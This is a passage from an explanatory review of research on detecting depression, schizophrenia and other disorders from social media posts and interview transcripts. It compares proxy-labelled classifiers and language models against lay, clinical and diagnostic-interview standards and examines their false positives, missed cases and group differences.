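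The 88 patients came from psychiatric departments, and structured clinical interviews had confirmed their diagnosis of schizophrenia. Researchers had screened the 55 healthy volunteers for psychiatric disorders. Everyone in both groups provided their Facebook or Twitter archives. The team trained a fourth classifier on about 80% of the participants and tested all four classifiers on the remaining 20 patients and 9 volunteers.

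Every classifier used the frequencies of 500 common words and short phrases in a person's writing, plus 50 measures from a psychological dictionary that sorts words into categories such as anger or the body. The researchers first tested each classifier by cross-validation, which means training it on part of a dataset, testing it on the rest, and repeating this until every part has been used for testing. They then applied it to the 29 people.

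| Classifier trained on | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on the 29 people | Patients missed, of 20 | Healthy people labelled patients, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of a support account | 0.95 | 0.20 | 18 | 5 |
| Self-reported diagnoses | 0.80 | 0.38 | 8 | 7 |
| Self-reports checked by psychiatrists | 0.85 | 0.51 | 5 | 8 |
| Clinically diagnosed patients | 0.76 | 0.82 | 6 | 1 |

Of the three classifiers, each trained on a different proxy for diagnosis, the one with the best cross-validation score did worst on patients, missing 18 of 20 people with schizophrenia. The classifier trained on checked self-reports found 15 of the 20, but only because it labelled most people as patients, including 8 of the 9 healthy volunteers. It classified 55% of the 29 people correctly, whereas labelling everyone a patient would have been correct for 69%.

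An AUC of 0.20 is worse than guessing, which would give 0.5. In four pairs out of five, the classifier rated the healthy person as more likely to have schizophrenia than the patient, so reversing its scores would give an AUC of 0.80. It had learned a real pattern, but one that predicted the opposite of the diagnosis. Followers of the support account wrote about mental health and rarely swore, so the classifier treated "mental" and "health" as signs of schizophrenia and swear words as signs of its absence. One of the real patients swore a great deal and was classified as healthy.

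The affiliation classifier labelled one healthy volunteer a patient. In the researchers' paraphrase, this person had written of taking a "mental screenshot of notes" and had asked "are you bad for my mental health", and both phrases contain heavily weighted words. The classifier trained on checked self-reports mislabelled another healthy volunteer, who often used "creepy", "hell", "jesus" and "help" in casual talk and when discussing popular culture. It also missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies. That patient's posts contained no evidence of schizophrenia, so a better method applied to the same posts might also have missed the illness.

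The test included only 9 healthy volunteers, so misclassifying one changes the false-positive rate by 11 percentage points. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.51 is roughly 0.28 to 0.74. That is still well below the 0.85 from cross-validation, but the classifier could be mediocre rather than useless. The results also may not generalize, because the patients were aged 15 to 35 and in treatment in one healthcare system.

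The change of platform is a bigger concern. The three proxy classifiers were trained on public tweets, while 99% of the posts from patients and volunteers came from Facebook, where most of the patients had private accounts. The patients also had much longer archives, with a median of about 28,500 posts each, compared with fewer than 1,700 per user in each proxy group. The classifier trained on patients was tested on the same kind of data, which gave it an advantage unrelated to better diagnoses.

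Ernala and colleagues defended mixing Facebook and Twitter posts by measuring how similar the language on the two sites was, on a scale where 1 means identical. The score was 0.98 for patients but only 0.84 for healthy volunteers. The researchers later compared the affiliation group with the patients on a closely related measure, and took a score of 0.907 as evidence that the two groups wrote differently. By the same reasoning, the healthy volunteers wrote differently on Facebook and Twitter, which may explain some of the false positives.

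The difference in platform cannot be the whole explanation, however. All three proxy classifiers faced the same difference, yet they did better on patients the more clinical judgement had gone into their training labels. The word weights also suggest that the labels were a cause. The affiliation classifier gave the most weight to terms such as "mental health", "illness" and "stigma", which seldom occurred in the patients' posts.

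### A thousand Twitter users and nine questionnaires

Kelley and colleagues used questionnaires instead of proxy labels. They recruited 1,006 Twitter users, mostly in the United States and Britain, who completed nine questionnaires and let the researchers analyse their previous year of activity on the site. The questionnaires covered depression, generalised anxiety, social anxiety, obsessive-compulsive symptoms, eating disorders, alcohol abuse, apathy, impulsivity and schizotypy (odd beliefs and perceptions that resemble mild psychotic symptoms). Questionnaire results don't depend on what someone chose to tweet, although they are not diagnoses.

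The team trained a model to predict each person's depression score from dictionary categories such as negative emotion or talk of the present. They trained it on 70% of the participants and tested it on the other 30%. The model explained 2.5% of the variance in depression, a correlation of 0.16. Using its prediction for each person instead of the group average would reduce the typical error by a little over 1%. Age, gender and scrambled text together explained 3.9% of the variance, and replacing the scrambled text with the real text raised that to 4.5%.

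The depression model was also not specific to depression. On the other questionnaires, its predictions explained 4.1% of the variance in generalised anxiety and 3.5% in schizotypy, compared with 2.5% for both depression and social anxiety. They explained about 1% for eating disorders and for obsessive-compulsive symptoms, and did not significantly predict alcohol abuse or impulsivity. The differences between such small percentages may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the model detected anything peculiar to depression.

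This is partly because the disorders share symptoms and often occur together. Kelley and colleagues cite an estimate that someone with major depression is 8.2 times as likely as someone without it to have generalised anxiety disorder. Psychologists have long linked frequent use of "I" and "me" with depression, but models of anxiety, eating disorders and schizotypy relied on those words too. Once the researchers removed what the conditions had in common, "I" was most closely associated with compulsivity and intrusive thoughts.

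This lack of specificity is acceptable in a distress rating, which names no disorder, but not in a disorder label. A program that labels someone depressed when she has an anxiety disorder has correctly detected a problem but misclassified her. Tests that compare depressed people only with healthy ones miss this error, because nobody in the sample has a different disorder.

The study also measured how much proxy labels inflate accuracy. The researchers relabelled their own participants, counting people as depressed if their tweets contained depression-related keywords. A classifier trained and tested on those labels reached an AUC of 0.83, with a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 89%. When the questionnaire's cutoff defined depression instead, the AUC was 0.57, the sensitivity 52% and the specificity 63%. The first classifier was good at recognising people who tweet about depression,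 but only half of those people scored above the questionnaire's cutoff.

Among 10,000 users, 10% of whom have depression, a classifier with the questionnaire-based figures would correctly flag 520 people and wrongly flag 3,330. About 13.5% of its flags would be right, compared with 10% if users were picked at random. An operator who relied on the keyword-based figures would expect about 43% of the flags to be right, and could discover the error only by assessing the people flagged.

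Kelley and colleagues had only 231 tweets per participant on average. An earlier study with around 4,500 posts per person achieved better predictions but did not test them on a separate group. Kelley and colleagues' model did improve with more text, but even in the quarter of participants who tweeted most, it explained only 4.3% of the variance in depression. It also relied on dictionary categories, which ignore context, and a neural network or a language model might extract more information. The questionnaires asked about symptoms at one point in time, whereas the tweets covered a whole year, so detecting an episode that had ended before the questionnaire would have looked like an error.

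Many established correlates of mental illness also predict it poorly in individuals, so it would be unfair to single out tweets. Adverse childhood experiences, for instance, predict mental health problems at 18 with an AUC of only 0.58, according to research that Kelley and colleagues cite. A weak correlate can still be useful for studying populations, or in combination with other information, but it doesn't justify telling one person that they are depressed.

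### More favourable results from Facebook

The best evidence in favour of these programs comes from *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues, 2018). The researchers asked patients at an emergency department in an American city to share their Facebook history and medical records. Of those who did, 114 had a diagnostic code for depression and enough earlier posts to analyse. The researchers compared each of them with five patients who had no such code, to reflect a realistic prevalence of about 17%.

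For each depressed patient, the study used only posts written before the diagnostic code first appeared in the hospital record, and it used posts from the same period for the controls. Taking the label from hospital records largely avoids the circularity, because the label doesn't depend on what the person posted. The classifier achieved an AUC of 0.69. The AUC was 0.72 when it used only posts from the last six months before the diagnosis, and 0.62 when it used posts from a window that ended three months before the diagnosis. The improvement closer to the diagnosis makes the result more believable, since a classifier that was responding to some accident of the sample would not be expected to improve in this way.

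The language that predicted the diagnosis was also a plausible sign of it. Patients who later received the diagnosis wrote more about tears, loneliness and pain, and used "I" more often. The text predicted the diagnosis better than demographic details (an AUC of 0.57) or the length and frequency of posts (0.59).

Eichstaedt and colleagues conclude that their Facebook classifier performs about as well as screening questionnaires. They rely on an earlier study of 1,551 older Americans, which compared questionnaires with diagnoses in insurance claims and found that the two often disagreed. The comparison therefore shows only that the classifier and the questionnaires match medical codes about equally well. The PHQ-9 does far better when researchers check it against clinical interviews, with the 85% sensitivity and specificity given earlier. Eichstaedt and colleagues did not test their classifier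 against clinical interviews.

The researchers acknowledge that medical codes are a proxy for depression. A code may record only that the patient mentioned having had depression in the past, and a patient whose depression nobody noticed counts as healthy. The topic most strongly associated with a later code contained the words "hospital", "pain" and "surgery". Depressed people do visit emergency departments more often, but people who often see doctors also have more chances to receive a code, so the classifier may partly have been predicting how often people see doctors. The researchers also excluded from the control group 36 people who took antidepressants without a depression code and 40 who had related diagnoses such as bipolar disorder. This made the labels cleaner, but a working system would have to classify such people too.

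Patient selection also limits the result. The team approached 11,224 patients, of whom 2,903 agreed to share their data and 1,175 could log in to Facebook. Among patients with a depression code and any Facebook posts, 28% had posted nothing before the code appeared, so the classifier could not have flagged them in advance. The researchers cross-validated the classifier within one hospital system and did not test it on patients elsewhere.

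Other work with clinical records supports the basic finding. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* linked about 20 million words from 999 consenting patients to their medical records. Facebook language improved on demographic predictions for 18 of 21 disease categories, including depression, anxiety and psychoses. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images posted to Facebook* studied people with clinician-confirmed schizophrenia-spectrum or mood disorders. Its algorithms distinguished them from healthy volunteers using Facebook activity from more than a year before their first psychiatric hospitalisation. The researchers compare Facebook data to an X-ray or blood test that a clinician might consult, and say it is not meant to diagnose anyone by itself.

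People write differently to a friend than to an audience. *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2023) compared Facebook posts and text messages from the same 120 people. On Facebook they wrote about leisure and shared pleasant feelings, while their text messages often contained plans, questions and the word "ok". Estimates from a depression model trained on Facebook posts correlated with PHQ-9 scores at 0.36 for Facebook posts and 0.29 for text messages. For a second model, which used a neural network to represent the text, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.08.

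Neither drop was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that a model trained on Facebook can be used on text messages. The first pair of figures supports this conclusion, but the second is equally consistent with the model failing on text messages, because 120 people are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.25 from one of 0.08. Participants had also written a median of 12,800 words on Facebook and only 3,607 in text messages, so the weaker results for messages may simply be due to having less text. The study compared two kinds of writing by the same adults, who had agreed to take part, and doesn't show how well the model would work on schoolwork or chatbot conversations.

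The Facebook studies suggest that ordinary writing contains information about depression, and more of it than Kelley and colleagues found on Twitter. Kelley and colleagues suggest that people may reveal more on Facebook. The amount of text probably matters too, since the depressed patients in the emergency department study had written an average of nearly 20,000 words each.

### Recent tests against stronger standards

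*Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) covers only depression models with standard labels, because most earlier reviews included studies with weak labels and were less reliable as a result.

*Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 50 independent studies of spoken and written language. Average accuracy was 80%, sensitivity 76% and AUC 0.79. Balanced accuracy, which averages sensitivity and specificity and so isn't inflated when one group is much larger than the other, was 71% in the 16 studies where it could be calculated. If that figure and the pooled sensitivity described a single classifier, its specificity would be about 66%, and at 10% prevalence about one in five people it flagged would have depression. This is only a rough estimate, because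 different studies contributed to each average, and speech in a research interview may be more informative than an online post.

A program will probably do no better on informal text than on transcripts of clinical interviews, in which a trained person has asked the right questions. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* tested 11 language models on 678 partial transcripts of interviews designed to identify people at high clinical risk of psychosis. The 373 people interviewed had been through a specialist assessment, and researchers' ratings were the standard for judging the models. The best-performing model identified 93% of those at high risk (its sensitivity) but also wrongly labelled 42% of the others as high risk (a specificity of 58%).

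Most of the errors came from treating ordinary experiences as symptoms. Their effect was moderate in this sample because 78% of the participants were at high risk. If 1% of a population were at high risk, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that only about 2% of the people flagged were at high risk. However, the models summarised the interviews well, with clinically relevant fabrications in only 3% of summaries, and their ratings of symptom severity agreed fairly closely with the researchers'. They could therefore help a specialist who is seeing the patient in person, even though their yes-or-no judgements lean towards illness.

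### Differences between groups, platforms and languages

A classifier may work for some people and fail for others, which its average performance doesn't show. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) recruited Black and white Facebook users in the United States. After matching by age and gender, they had 868 people in two equal groups. Participants completed the PHQ-9 and shared their status updates. The researchers trained one model on each group's posts, using similar amounts of text, and tested both models on both groups. The table gives the correlation between predicted and reported depression.

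| Model trained on | Tested on white users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black users' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A shortage of Black users in the training data, the usual explanation for such a gap, could account for the top row but not the bottom one. The model in the bottom row was trained only on Black users' posts, yet it still predicted their depression poorly and did somewhat better on white users. The model in the top row explained about 15% of the variance in depression among white users and under 2% among Black users. Models built on a neural network's representation of the text showed the same pattern.

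Individual markers of depression also failed for Black users. White users with more severe depression more often used "I" and words about worthlessness, self-criticism and feeling like an outsider, whereas Black users' use of these words did not vary with depression.

A classifier that relies on self-criticism or a rise in "I" will probably miss depression in Black users, because it will score those with depression no higher than anyone else. False positives are also possible. Black participants used "I" more than white participants, whether or not they were depressed, so a classifier trained on white users to treat "I" as a warning sign would raise the scores of healthy Black users. Rai and colleagues report correlations rather than counts of errors at a cutoff, so their study can't show which error would be more common. That would depend on the other words in the model and the threshold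 the operator chose.

The researchers suggest that depression may not show in the language of Black people, or that it may show in features they did not measure, such as other categories of words or tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that the setting may better explain the result, because Facebook posts are public and many people consider it taboo to disclose mental illness. Black people who also face prejudice have more reason to keep such feelings for private conversations. He adds that the neural network in the study was trained on books and Wikipedia, and that newer language models, trained on far more varied text, might interpret Black users' posts more accurately.

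Those are reasonable objections to the idea that Black people don't express depression in words, and the study does little to establish that idea. But they don't solve the classifiers' problem, because a program that scans public sites will miss people who hold back there, whatever their reason. Researchers can test De Freitas's suggestion about newer models by using the same matched design with private messages or chatbot conversations instead of status updates.

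In the emergency department study, 70% of patients were Black and the classifier still reached an AUC of 0.69, but this overall figure doesn't show how well it worked for Black patients separately. The two studies also tested their classifiers against different standards. A diagnostic code reflects contact with doctors as well as symptoms, so references to hospitals and surgery could help predict a code even if they revealed little about someone's mood.

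Platforms differ in their markers of depression as well as in their users. *Predicting Depression From Language-Based Emotion Dynamics* found that among about thirty Facebook users, those with more severe depression posted more often (a correlation of 0.48), while on Twitter posting frequency had no significant relation to depression. The Twitter users also wrote more negatively overall than the Facebook users. If that difference holds more widely, a classifier whose baseline for negativity came from Facebook would produce false positives on Twitter, and one whose baseline came from Twitter would miss cases on Facebook. The study can only suggest these differences between platforms, because it had few participants and different people on each site.

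Jin and colleagues made a much larger comparison, between Weibo users and an existing collection of English-language Twitter users who had reported the same disorders. It covered depression, bipolar disorder, generalised anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. The groups clustered mainly by platform in their vocabulary, posting hours, symptoms and life events. Depressed Weibo users, for example, resembled anxious Weibo users more than they resembled depressed Twitter users.

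The two collections differ in language, culture, site design and the method of finding users, and the researchers say that they can't separate these influences. The groups also rest on proxy labels, so part of the difference may reflect who announces a diagnosis on each site rather than how depressed people write. Either way, a classifier trained to detect depression on English-language Twitter learns patterns specific to that setting, and on Weibo it may miss depressed users and flag healthy ones at rates that nobody has measured.

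## Experiments with language models as judges of distress and disorder

A language model needs no proxy labels, but using one still requires a threshold for how much evidence justifies an answer such as "moderate distress" or "depression", and a short prompt rarely sets one. Researchers have tested which thresholds models apply by comparing their answers with the judgments of ordinary readers and clinicians and with the results of diagnostic interviews. Models have mostly found more distress in short posts than people did, but some have missed illness in long interviews about people's lives.

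### Readers and models judging the same posts

Aquilina and colleagues took posts from six Reddit forums for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers, none of them mainly about mental health. At least four members of the relevant group and at least four non-members rated each of the 1,198 posts. In total, 321 raters made 9,587 judgments. Non-members saw only the text, while members also knew which forum a post came from and, if they were new to that forum, browsed it for five to ten minutes first.

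Everyone used the same rubric. "None" meant the writer expressed no negative feeling of their own, or only a trivial or passing one. "Mild" meant an explicit negative feeling with no stated effect on daily life, or with signs of coping. "Moderate or above" required interference with sleep, work, study or relationships, explicit hopelessness or worthlessness, or any thought of suicide or self-harm. The researchers combined each group's ratings of a post into a single grade, giving less weight to inconsistent raters. They then judged the models against the insiders' grade.

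They tested 13 model configurations. Nine were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: three versions each of Olmo-3-7B, Ministral-3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The other four were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort.

The open-weight models agreed with insiders on 31% to 44% of the posts that insiders rated as showing no distress or mild distress, and most of the errors overestimated the distress. On posts that insiders rated moderate or above, the same models agreed with them about 85% of the time.

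Some of that gap comes from the three-grade scale. A judge can only err upwards on a "none" post and downwards on a "moderate or above" post, so even an unbiased but careless judge would overrate the "none" posts. The outsiders' grades give a better idea of ordinary disagreement, as they were higher than the insiders' for 18% of all posts and lower for 19%. The table gives the same two figures for the models, along with their results on the 40 posts per forum that the researchers drew at random. The open-weight rows are for the versions trained to reason before answering.

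| Model | Too high, all posts | Too low, all posts | Too high, random posts | Too low, random posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 42.5% | 3.8% | 38.4% | 5.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 33.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 23.2% | 14.9% | 18.1% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.5% | 9.2% | 19.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.6% | 19.6% | 14.3% | 20.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.6% | 33.7% | 6.3% | 30.0% |

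The random posts matter because the researchers had selected most of the others for signs of distress, first with keywords and then with another language model. Insiders rated distress as moderate or higher in 40% of the full set, but in only 19% of the random posts. Every model in the table overrated distress less often on the random posts, and the open-weight models' accuracy on posts with no or mild distress rose from 44% to 54%. Most of the errors Olmo and Ministral made were still overratings, while Qwen3 overrated and underrated distress about equally often.

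GPT-5, like Gemini 2.5 Pro, overrated about half of the "none" posts, but with minimal reasoning it also underrated 39% of the posts at moderate or above. It appears to overuse the middle grade. More reasoning effort left the overrating of calmer posts unchanged and raised the underrating of the most distressed ones to 47%.

An operator who chose Claude Opus 4 to avoid false alarms would have to accept that it missed much more distress. It overrated only 21.5% of the "none" posts, but it rated 30% of all the random posts too low. Insiders saw some distress in about 48% of the random posts, so Claude Opus 4 underrated roughly six in ten of the posts in which they saw distress.

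The models graded posts at least as well as individual people did. On macro-F1, an agreement score that counts the three grades equally, the median insider scored 0.567 against the rest of the group, while GPT-5 scored 0.615 and the best Qwen3 version 0.612. People disagree a great deal about distress, but their errors partly cancel out when several of them read the same post. A model that tends to overrate distress will do so across every account it scans.

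The study's standard is lay opinion, so "too high" means only higher than the judgments of paid American crowd workers from the same community. In one post, a veteran described feeling about to lose touch with reality because of fireworks. Other veterans called this mild, and outsiders called it moderate or above. The veterans may have recognised a familiar annual ordeal, or they may have grown used to symptoms that a clinician would want to treat, but the study does not show which.

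When the two groups disagreed, the models were much more likely to overrate distress along with the outsiders than to underrate it with them. The open-weight models overrated distress in 64% to 89% of the 210 posts where outsiders saw more of it than insiders, and underrated it in 13% to 41% of the 231 posts where outsiders saw less.

### How the models justified high ratings

To look for reasons, Aquilina and colleagues read the explanations that Olmo-3 and Qwen3 wrote for 37 posts. When the models overrated a post, they had usually focused on a dramatic phrase or inferred damage to someone's daily life that the post didn't mention.

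One poster on the men's forum asked how other men with high incomes and no family felt. He added, in the researchers' paraphrase, "I feel like a mutilated victory. Honestly, I lost all hope." Qwen3 matched "lost all hope" to the rubric's criterion of explicit hopelessness, found nothing to soften the phrase, such as a mention of seeking help, and chose "moderate or above" with high confidence. The post describes no trouble with sleep, work or relationships, and it partly asks other men about their experiences, but neither point changed the grade. Olmo-3 gave the same grade.

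The error is partly due to the rubric, which makes explicit hopelessness sufficient for the top grade. Qwen3 applied it literally, but a person using the same rubric can still treat the phrase as exaggeration. A model could likewise take Ruth's "I can't do this any more" as hopelessness and put her in the top grade because of those six words.

The second tendency appears in Qwen3's rating of a post about an "existential crisis", which the writer blamed on partners who said they didn't feel needed. Insiders rated the distress as mild, but Qwen3 rated it "moderate or above" because it treated "existential crisis" as a sign of worthlessness and the partners' complaint as damage to relationships.

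These explanations are only suggestive, because a model's description of its reasoning may not match how it reached the answer. Researchers could test the first habit directly by replacing the dramatic phrase with a plainer one and leaving the rest of the post unchanged.

### Telling the model who is writing

If models misread people because they lack context about the community, providing that context should help. To test this, the researchers reran the open-weight models with instructions to read as a member of the forum. In another version, they also added example posts with the community's grades.

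Agreement improved modestly for the smaller models. Macro-F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.59 for one version of Ministral-3 and hardly changed for Qwen3. With the examples included, overrating fell in all six forums, but underrating rose. On the men's forum, overrating fell from 27% to 24% and underrating rose from 12% to 18%, so the total error increased. Total error fell by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the other five forums, although underrating roughly doubled on the women's forum, from 8% to 17%.

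A veteran's post illustrates the trade-off. The writer felt guilty about an expected disability award because they had never seen combat, and mentioned "icky thoughts" about self-harm. Insiders rated the post mild. Without context, Qwen3 classified the phrase as a euphemism for suicidal thinking and gave the post the top grade. Adding examples led it to match the post to a routine question about benefits and grade it "none", despite the mention of self-harm.

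### Clinicians as the standard

Settanni, Quilghini and Marengo (2025), in *Assessing the accuracy and consistency of large language models*, compared how three models and trained clinicians judged the urgency of intervention for 425 Italian-language Reddit posts. This task is closer to a risk alert than to a distress rating. The models' ratings correlated moderately to strongly with the clinicians' but consistently overestimated the urgency, so a model can put posts in roughly the right order and still rate too many as urgent.

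Claude 3.5 Sonnet was sensitive but prone to false positives in that study, whereas the later Claude Opus 4 was the most conservative model in the Reddit comparison above. The studies also used different tasks and languages, so the reversal can't be attributed to any one difference, but it is a reason not to assume that one company's models share a fixed tendency.

In *Patterns vs. Patients*, Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues (2025) instead asked six clinicians and 16 models to diagnose people from Polish transcripts of interviews, each 50 to 70 minutes long, in which they told their life stories. There were only seven people, whose diagnoses four other clinicians had confirmed: three with borderline personality disorder (unstable moods, relationships and sense of self), three with narcissistic personality disorder (an inflated but fragile sense of self-importance) and one healthy volunteer.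 The clinicians and models named each diagnosis in their own words, and the models did so three times per transcript.

The models recognised borderline disorder in 98% of their attempts at the borderline patients, compared with 67% for the clinicians. But 27% of the models' borderline diagnoses were wrong, while none of the clinicians' were. The models recognised narcissistic disorder in only 3.5% of their attempts at the narcissistic patients, compared with 33% for the clinicians. Most models scored 12 out of 21 for diagnosis, which is the score a model would get if it were right about the borderline patients and the healthy volunteer every time and wrong about the narcissistic patients every time. The models also diagnosed avoidant personality disorder 54 times, although nobody in the sample had it.

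Drożdż and colleagues suspect that the word "narcissist" made the models less likely to give that diagnosis. It is an everyday insult, and developers train models to be agreeable, so a model may avoid applying it to someone telling their own story. The models judged the severity of the narcissistic patients' problems correctly more often than the clinicians did (41% against 22%), which suggests that they detected a problem but gave it another name. The larger research literature on borderline disorder could also have made the models more likely to choose that label. Giving models a neutral description of narcissistic disorder instead of its name would help distinguish between the two explanations.

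The two Gemini Pro models did best, averaging 65% across diagnosis and severity, compared with 44% for the clinicians. But the clinicians could not observe or question the patients, and their diagnoses agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. Several said the text gave them too little information. The clinicians marked 19% of their diagnoses as guesses, an option the models never used. With three patients per disorder, the percentages could be quite different in another sample.

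### Telling similar disorders apart

Confusion between disorders is easier to study when the right answer is known in advance. For *MENTALBENCH* (2026), researchers and psychiatric experts turned the DSM-5's criteria for 23 disorders into explicit rules. They then had language models write 24,750 fictional cases that followed the rules, each with four diagnoses to choose from.

The better models apply diagnostic criteria well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right disorder in 94% of fictional cases written like medical notes and 91% of those written as fragmentary first-person accounts. The second result is encouraging for analysing informal text, but the patients in these cases always mentioned the minimum evidence needed for their diagnosis, which real people often don't.

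The models did much worse when two disorders shared most of their symptoms. Some of these cases left out the fact needed to decide between the disorders, so the correct answer was to name both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 15% of such cases and GPT-5.1 in 22%. When they failed, it was usually because they settled on one disorder too early. When the deciding fact was included, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the single right answer 75% of the time and GPT-5.1 70%. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, named both disorders in 53% of the ambiguous cases but found the single right answer in only 9% of the clear ones, because it kept disorders that the facts had ruled out.

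Models often confused major depression with bipolar disorder and with adjustment disorder, which is a reaction to a stressful event. They also had trouble recognising persistent depressive disorder, a diagnosis that depends on how long the low mood has lasted. Among psychotic conditions, they mixed up schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and bipolar disorder with psychotic features. Telling these three apart depends on whether psychosis and mood episodes occur together. Posts are particularly poor evidence of how long symptoms lasted and in what order they appeared, so a program that labels people from posts will probably make these errors more often.

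The wording of the question also affected the results. When the prompt said to choose only one answer, all the models the researchers compared did well on the clear cases. They could pick the right disorder but could not determine how many disorders to name without being told. The benchmark can't show how often a model would label a healthy person as having a disorder, because every fictional patient has one.

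### Interviews in which models missed illness

Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues reported errors in the other direction in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (May 2026). They used transcripts of 555 spoken interviews about stressful experiences, in which nobody asked directly about psychiatric symptoms. The interviewees had also completed a structured diagnostic interview. By that standard, 27.0% had an anxiety disorder, 14.6% had major depression, 22.5% had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 51.7% had at least one current disorder. Five models read each transcript and answered yes or no for each condition.

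GPT-4.1 Mini had the best accuracy for depression, at 86%, but answering "no" for everyone would have scored 85%. For anxiety, its accuracy was 72%, and that same answer would have scored 73%. The Matthews correlation coefficient gives no credit for always answering "no". A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The five models scored between 0.16 and 0.38 on the four tasks.

The researchers counted certain words in GPT-4.1 Mini's explanations to find out why it missed some diagnoses. Its explanations mentioned coping, support from others and good functioning more often when it missed an anxiety disorder than when it identified one (1.28 mentions on average against 0.74). Explanations for missed cases of depression mentioned disruption to daily life less often than those for correctly identified cases. In one sample output, the model did not identify depression because the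 participant took pride in work, had strong family support and coped well with stress. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model often recognised symptoms but discounted them when the person seemed to be managing.

That is plausible, and a clinician would be right to worry about it, since many people with serious anxiety hold down jobs. But part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The explanations for missed anxiety and PTSD cases also contained more symptom words than those for detected cases, and the researchers take this as a sign that the model had identified the symptoms. A keyword count can't easily distinguish a symptom the model identified from one it ruled out. In the same sample output, the model wrote that there were no clear reports of low mood, anhedonia (loss of pleasure) or hopelessness, and all three terms are on the researchers' list of symptom words. This problem affects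 the finding about good functioning less, though that finding also concerns what one model wrote rather than how it decided.

Not every model in the study tended to miss disorders. GPT-4o Mini was right about anxiety disorders only 49% of the time. Even missing all 150 people who had one would explain only about half of its errors, so it must have wrongly labelled at least a third of the other people as having one.

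### Why the direction of error changes

The simplest explanation is that how a model ranks people by severity is separate from where it sets the threshold, and that the threshold shifts easily. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. It gave 11 models spoken accounts from 1,437 people and asked them to estimate each person's score on a PTSD questionnaire. When the prompt for one Llama model included a summary of how scores were distributed in the group, its average error fell from 11.0 points to 7.8, but the correlation between its estimates and the real scores rose only from 0.44 to 0.45. The summary corrected the level of the estimates and left their order almost unchanged.

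The Reddit experiment fits this account. Telling models about the community made them overrate less and underrate more, much as raising a cutoff would, and total error changed little. If this account is right, an operator can trade one kind of error for the other by changing the prompt, but will need better evidence about the person to reduce both.

The kind of text being judged can also affect where a model draws the line between ill and well. People often post because something is wrong, and they have no reason to add that they went to work and had a nice lunch. Zhu and colleagues' interviewers asked about an ordinary day, a very positive event and a time of feeling supported, as well as a very negative event and a time of feeling rejected. Nearly every transcript would therefore contain some evidence of coping, whether or not the person was ill. In the psychosis study described earlier,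 interviewers asked about symptoms, and the best model wrongly labelled 42% of the people who were not at high risk.

The studies also compare the models against different standards. When a lay reader and a model judge the same sentences, the model's ratings will look too high if it adds anything of its own. A diagnostic interview brings out symptoms that may never have come up in the conversation the model judged, so some of the people the models missed may have said nothing that would have revealed their illness to anyone.

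Differences in training that have little to do with psychiatry also affect a model's ratings. On the same posts and with the same prompt, the version of Qwen3 trained to follow instructions overrated 42% of posts, while the version trained to reason overrated 23%. Aquilina and colleagues also compared small models that differed only in what text their developers had left out of the training data. The one trained without Reddit text called nearly every post mild, and the one trained without mathematics and code called nearly every post "none". These models were weak even with the full data, so the result is little evidence about commercial products, but it shows how arbitrary a model's default rating can be. The newest models in these experiments, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025, and their successors may rate posts differently.

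Each experiment used its own models, material, question and standard, so none of them isolates any one of these causes. A cleaner test would give one model both the posts and the interview transcripts of the same people, ask the same question about each, and check the answers against a clinical diagnosis.

### A depression score for 469,692 posts

Researchers have already applied such judgments on a large scale. Gulino and Petrucci (2026), in *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models*, collected 469,692 posts from four Reddit forums about mental health and used Gemma 3 27B to score each one for depression. The model decides whether each of eight emotions or states is present (1) or absent (0), and the program adds them up with weights:

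*S = anger + cognitive dysfunction + emptiness + loneliness + sadness + 2 × hopelessness + 2 × worthlessness + 3 × suicide intent*

A score of 0 or 1 means minimal or no depression, 2 to 4 mild, 5 or 6 moderate, and 7 or more severe. In the paper's sample output, the model detects cognitive dysfunction, loneliness, sadness, hopelessness and worthlessness, whose weights add up to 7, so the post counts as severe. The paper gives the maximum score as 13, although the weights add up to 12.

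Gulino and Petrucci chose the weights on clinical grounds and modelled the cutoffs on those of depression questionnaires such as the PHQ-9. But the PHQ-9 measures how often each symptom has occurred over two weeks, while this score is based only on what a single post expresses. The score therefore turns something like a distress rating into a disorder label. If the model found sadness and hopelessness in Ruth's post, she would score 3, or mild depression. If it also took "this" to mean being alive, she would score 6, or moderate depression. A post that expressed only suicide intent would score 3, or mild depression.

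The researchers tested how well the model identifies emotions. On a separate set of Reddit posts, 73% of the emotions it reported matched the human annotators' labels, and it found 77% of those the annotators had marked. They also note that scores stayed stable over time and differed sensibly between forums, with about 43% of posts on r/depression scoring 7 or more, compared with about 3% on r/anxiety. This shows that the score varies with what people write about on each forum, but not that 43% of the r/depression posts came from people with severe depression. One of the four forums is for partners of depressed people, and the prompt asks which emotions apply to the comment without asking whose they are, so a wife's account of her husband's despair could raise her own score.

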